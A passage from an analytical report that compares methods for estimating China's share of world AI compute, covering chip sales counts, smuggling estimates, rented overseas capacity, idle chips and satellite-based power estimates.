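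Errors that affect every country in the same proportion cancel in a share. If half of every country's total were dense 8-bit compute misread as 16-bit, correcting the error would cut every total by a quarter and leave the shares at 75, 15 and 10 percent. But sources on American clusters usually name the chip, so precision errors mainly affect China's total.

### Counting chips instead of FLOP/s

A researcher can avoid quoted totals by counting the chips that manufacturers sell and multiplying by one datasheet rate for each model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this for NVIDIA from 2022, Google from 2023, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei from 2024. It keeps the precision the same by using each chip's dense 8-bit rate, except for chips without an 8-bit mode, which it counts at their 16-bit rate.

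Sales data show how much compute exists but not where it is, so Epoch AI uses customs records to locate it and adds the chips that countries make for themselves. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10% in China, a ratio of about 7 to 1.

Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, gives more detail on these figures. It reports that the US received 60–63% of new compute each year from 2022 to 2024, then about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. If the newsletter relays the numbers correctly, the 75% US share from Pilz and colleagues was probably too high for the world as a whole in March 2025, since most of the compute that existed then dated from those earlier years.

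The newsletter also gives China 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the compute, so the average chip in China has about half the peak performance of the average chip elsewhere. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares leading chips and estimates that it might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs to match a cluster of 100,000 NVIDIA B200s. An estimate of China's compute from chip numbers alone would therefore be too high, and one that assumed the wrong chip model could be off by a factor of three.

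Peak rates may also overstate the performance of Chinese chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reported that Huawei had overtaken NVIDIA during the previous year as China's main source of AI compute in rated FLOP/s, but noted that real performance might differ. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

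Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as NVIDIA in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. These estimates are based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which the chips need. Epoch AI finds that even smuggling ten times its domestic supply in 2028 would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of NVIDIA's.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the world's AI chips by owner, using vendors' disclosures, analysts' estimates and media reports. It finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American, but their combined share is not the US share, because they also build data centres abroad. The data groups Chinese buyers into a single category and leaves out smuggled chips.

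### Smuggled, rented and idle chips

Smuggling may be the largest gap in the supply figures for China. Epoch AI's smuggling study estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The study combines two estimates. The first starts with 282,000 H100-equivalents that, according to indictments and journalists, went missing or were diverted on the way to other buyers. Half of that comes from one case, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of NVIDIA hardware. Epoch AI then adjusts for possibly false allegations and undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of diverted compute, with a central value of 25% based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

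The second estimate, made from the buyers' side, multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, and allows for chips that never pass through a dealer. The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are close enough to be somewhat reassuring, though both estimates depend on what reporters and prosecutors happened to find.

Epoch AI equates the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents with about 3% of the world's compute, which implies a world total of 22 million. China's legal and domestic chips, at 1.2 million H100-equivalents, would be 5.5% of that. Adding smuggled chips raises China's share to 8.5%, or between 6.8% and 12.7% across the interval for the smuggling estimate. Counting chip supply avoids the uncertainty about number formats but adds uncertainty about smuggling. The top of the resulting range is nearly twice the bottom, which is about the same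 as the difference between 8-bit and 16-bit.

Customs records offer a partial check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, a gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A count based on Malaysia's records would still include those chips in Malaysia's total.

Renting raises a different problem, because Chinese companies can legally use chips in other countries' data centres. A customs count assigns a rented chip in Malaysia to Malaysia, and an ownership count assigns it to the cloud company. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted such chips as Chinese. It added legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and overseas access to reach about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but was confident only of the order of magnitude.

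More than a third of that total was rented. By November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* had presented a new model that put the rented share lower, at about a fifth, or a third counting only compute suited to training the most advanced models. The same article describes a US rule of 16 November 2026 that requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. If the government enforces the rule, licence applications could give officials their first systematic data on rented capacity.

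The table compares the national estimates for China.

| Estimate for China | Million H100-equivalents | Smuggled chips | Rented abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, legal and domestic supply, end of 2025 | about 1.2 | no | no |
| Epoch AI, with median smuggling, end of 2025 | about 1.9 | yes | no |
| Official total of 1,590 EFLOPS in FP16, end of 2025 | 1.6 | unclear | unclear |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.8 | yes | yes |

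China's official total, converted to H100s at the chip's 16-bit rate, falls between Epoch AI's two figures, which supports the total's FP16 label. The same total would require 23.7 million H100s if it were measured in FP32, more than the world had, and 0.8 million if it were measured in dense 8-bit, fewer than China had acquired legally.

None of these estimates shows how many chips are working. Epoch AI generally counts a chip when the vendor books the revenue, which can happen when it reaches a server assembler, weeks or months before a data centre switches it on. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* takes idle chips into account by starting from the work that Chinese AI systems do:

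1. Running models for users takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s working non-stop.
2. Deployed chips are busy about 55% of the time, so the country needs 431,000 of them.
3. Training adds 128,000, for a total of about 558,000.
4. Only 20% of all chips are operating at any moment, because others are in reserve, in transit or not yet connected. Dividing by 20% gives 2.8 million.

The result matches the supply-side estimate, which the author had not seen. But the match depends mostly on the choice of 20% in the last step. ChinaTalk gives 10% to 30% as the possible range, which would change the result to 5.6 million at 10% or 1.9 million at 30%. Comparing installed chips can also mislead if American companies keep a larger part of their stock running than Chinese companies do.

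### Estimating from power and satellite images

In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI estimates the power of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from cooling equipment visible in satellite images, so the power estimate does not depend on what Huawei announces. Epoch AI judges that a building is running when its structure is complete and its cooling fans look blurred in the images. In August 2026 the site had three running buildings and 170 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI converts the 170 megawatts to 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 160 EFLOPS in 8-bit, which is about 7% of the compute at the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

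The conversion from power to H100-equivalents depends on which chips the buildings contain. Epoch AI assumes Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, which works out to roughly 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent. An H100 with its share of the server needs about 1,270 watts, so 170 megawatts could instead run 133,000 H100s, 65% more compute. For a sixth building, due in 2028, Epoch AI assumes the newer Ascend 950DT and that 76% of the racks will be full. That projection works out to about 3,600 watts per H100-equivalent.

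The same uncertainty would affect a national total. If a satellite survey found 3 gigawatts of AI computing equipment in China, the country would have 2.4 million, 1.4 million or 0.8 million H100-equivalents, depending on which of the three rates applied. Such a survey is not yet possible with public data, because Epoch AI's directory of large data centres covers only a minority of the world's compute.

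The assumption about which chips are at Horinger is fairly safe, because Huawei owns them and makes its own chips. A cloud company's data centre with the same row of fans could hold Ascends, legally imported H20s or smuggled B200s.
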